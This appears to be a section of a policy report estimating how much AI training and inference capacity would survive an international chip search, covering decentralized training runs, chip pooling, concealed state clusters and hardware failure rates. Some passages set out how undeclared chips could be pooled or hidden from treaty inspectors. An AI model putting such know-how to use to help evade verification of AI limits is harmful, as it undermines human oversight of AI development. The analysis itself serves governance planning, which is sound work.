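In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step over links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Home internet connections upload about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way over such connections would take 5,000 years.

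*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways to train a model on chips in different places. A large company can link several of its own data centers, or many independent owners can pool their chips over the internet. If a search left a dozen large sites intact, perhaps in countries that refused to join, the distance between them would be a minor obstacle. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates how a 10-gigawatt training run could be spread across a dozen sites over thousands of kilometers. Pooling the chips that a strict search would miss is much harder, since most would be in small groups.

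The usual solution is DiLoCo, in which groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used a variant to train a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants took part at a time, each with at least eight B200s. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then compressed their changes to the model more than 146-fold and exchanged them in about 70 seconds. The chips therefore spent 94.5% of the time computing, compared with 82% in INTELLECT-1, an earlier experiment with a much smaller model.

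The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models were trained on different data, so the result shows that the method works but does not rule out drawbacks.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) used weaker hardware. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. No machine needed enough memory for the whole model, because each held only a slice and passed compressed results to the next. The system processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a centralized group of H100s. It kept working even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

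The table estimates each run's size with the standard rule of six operations per parameter for each token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Usually up to 160 B200s in 20 groups | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (the Agora run) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10^22 |

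Even Covenant-72B's training run was about 200 times smaller than a run of 10^26 operations. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports that its method can train a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over a 1-gigabit-per-second network.

Time spent communicating is not the only loss. Copies that train separately drift apart, so the combined model learns less from the same computation. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight costs as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the loss for *n* groups is:

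loss factor = 1.5^(log *n* ÷ log 8)

For 10,000 groups the factor is 6, so they would need six times as much computation as a single site for the same result. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and no experiment has come close to testing it. Dividing by the factor gives the useful work that 200,000 H100e could do:

| How the 200,000 H100e are divided | Loss factor | Equivalent operations at one site in 90 days |
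|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| 40 groups of 5,000 | 2.1 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 200 groups of 1,000 | 2.8 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 groups of 20 | 6.0 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

Communication would reduce the total by a further 5 to 18% if it were as efficient as in Covenant-72B or INTELLECT-1. Even in the last row, the leftover chips could still perform close to 10^26 operations in 90 days. With groups of the same size, 1% of the December 2026 stock could do the equivalent of about 2 × 10^26 operations, and 0.1% about 3 × 10^25.

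Memory also limits small groups. Each group in Covenant-72B needed eight B200s to train a copy of a 72-billion-parameter model. A model with a trillion parameters would not fit in a group of 20 H100s during training, so the groups would have to split it among themselves, as Avraham and colleagues did with a far smaller model. If that works for models this large, gaming cards would be useful too. The residual excludes them, but the flagship cards alone total roughly 2 million H100e, nine times the strict total.

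### Whether anyone could bring the chips together

The calculation assumes that one person controls all the leftover chips, but they would belong to thousands of owners, most of whom do not know of each other. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulates proteins on its members' computers. Epoch AI puts its peak at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, equal to about 6,000 H100s at the speed assumed here. A network of that size would need about 16 months to perform 10^26 operations, not counting any losses from pooling the computers.

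Paying participants could attract more hardware than relying on volunteers. Epoch AI estimates that the Bitcoin network uses equipment worth $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt-scale AI site. It also finds that the computation used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. It expects these runs to remain behind the largest runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4, this decade because their organizers will struggle to collect enough chips. At the same growth rate, however, going from Covenant-72B to 10^26 operations would take less than two years, although a ban would make it much harder to recruit participants.

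Scher and colleagues consider it "somewhat impractical" to reach their draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations with undeclared chips. That is reasonable for one group of 16 H100s, which would need about five years at the speed assumed here. But 10,000 groups of 20 would need less than a day if they could cooperate, so the claim depends on inspectors catching people who try to pool chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that inspectors very probably would catch them. An operation open to strangers would be hard to keep secret because it has to advertise for participants.

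A government could avoid that problem by using only its own chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each, and could secretly supply hundreds of megawatts to a network of them. Forty clusters of 5,000 H100s would need about 290 megawatts for their computing equipment. The most worrying chips left over would therefore be those at a few dozen medium-sized sites under one authority, even if many more survived in universities and small companies.

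### Running and improving existing models

Running an existing model takes far less hardware than training a new one. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter fits on an ordinary hard drive, and it can run in the memory of 16 H100s with some room left for users' conversations.

Separate copies of a model do not have to exchange data, so the chips would lose almost no capacity if they were divided into small groups. If the 200,000 H100e were all H100s, they could run 12,500 copies at once. At 20 sessions per copy, about a tenth of what SemiAnalysis ran on one server of B200s in a recent test, they could run 250,000 AI agents. A search that removed 99% of the world's computing power would make AI scarce and expensive, but it would not eliminate any model whose file survived.

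People with an existing model could also make it more capable through reinforcement learning. Much of that work is running the model to produce attempts at a task, which scattered chips can do. In the INTELLECT-2 project, according to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines helped improve a 32-billion-parameter model this way. The machines producing attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model.

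Later stages of training can produce large gains. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan's data show that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were nearly equal after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Yet their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index against 137 for GPT-4.5, which had done better in pretraining. Anthropic tested the models under varying conditions, so the exact differences are uncertain. A limit on new pretraining runs would still allow anyone with a good model and a modest number of chips to improve that model through later training.

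### How quickly the leftover chips would fail

Without new production, the remaining computing power would shrink as chips broke. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly by faults in GPUs or their memory. That is about 17 interruptions a year for every 100 chips. Operators can often restart after a fault, so 17% is a high estimate of the share of chips that break each year. Parshall's figure of one repair visit a year for every 16 chips suggests a share of about 6%.

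| Chips lost each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 73% | 54% |
| 17% | 39% | 16% |

At the higher rate, 200,000 H100e would fall to about 79,000 in five years. If those were all at one site, they could still perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. A shortage of spare parts could speed up the decline, because a failed power supply or circuit board can idle all eight chips in a server. Owners could strip broken servers for parts, which is easier for large sites than for someone with a single machine. But owners would also stop retiring working chips early if nobody could buy newer ones.

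Better algorithms could far more than offset these losses. If the computation needed for a given level of capability keeps falling threefold a year, a stock that loses 17% of its chips in the first year could still do 2.5 times as much useful training at the end of that year as at the start. The remaining chips would become less dangerous over time only if progress in algorithms also slowed to a small fraction of its present rate.
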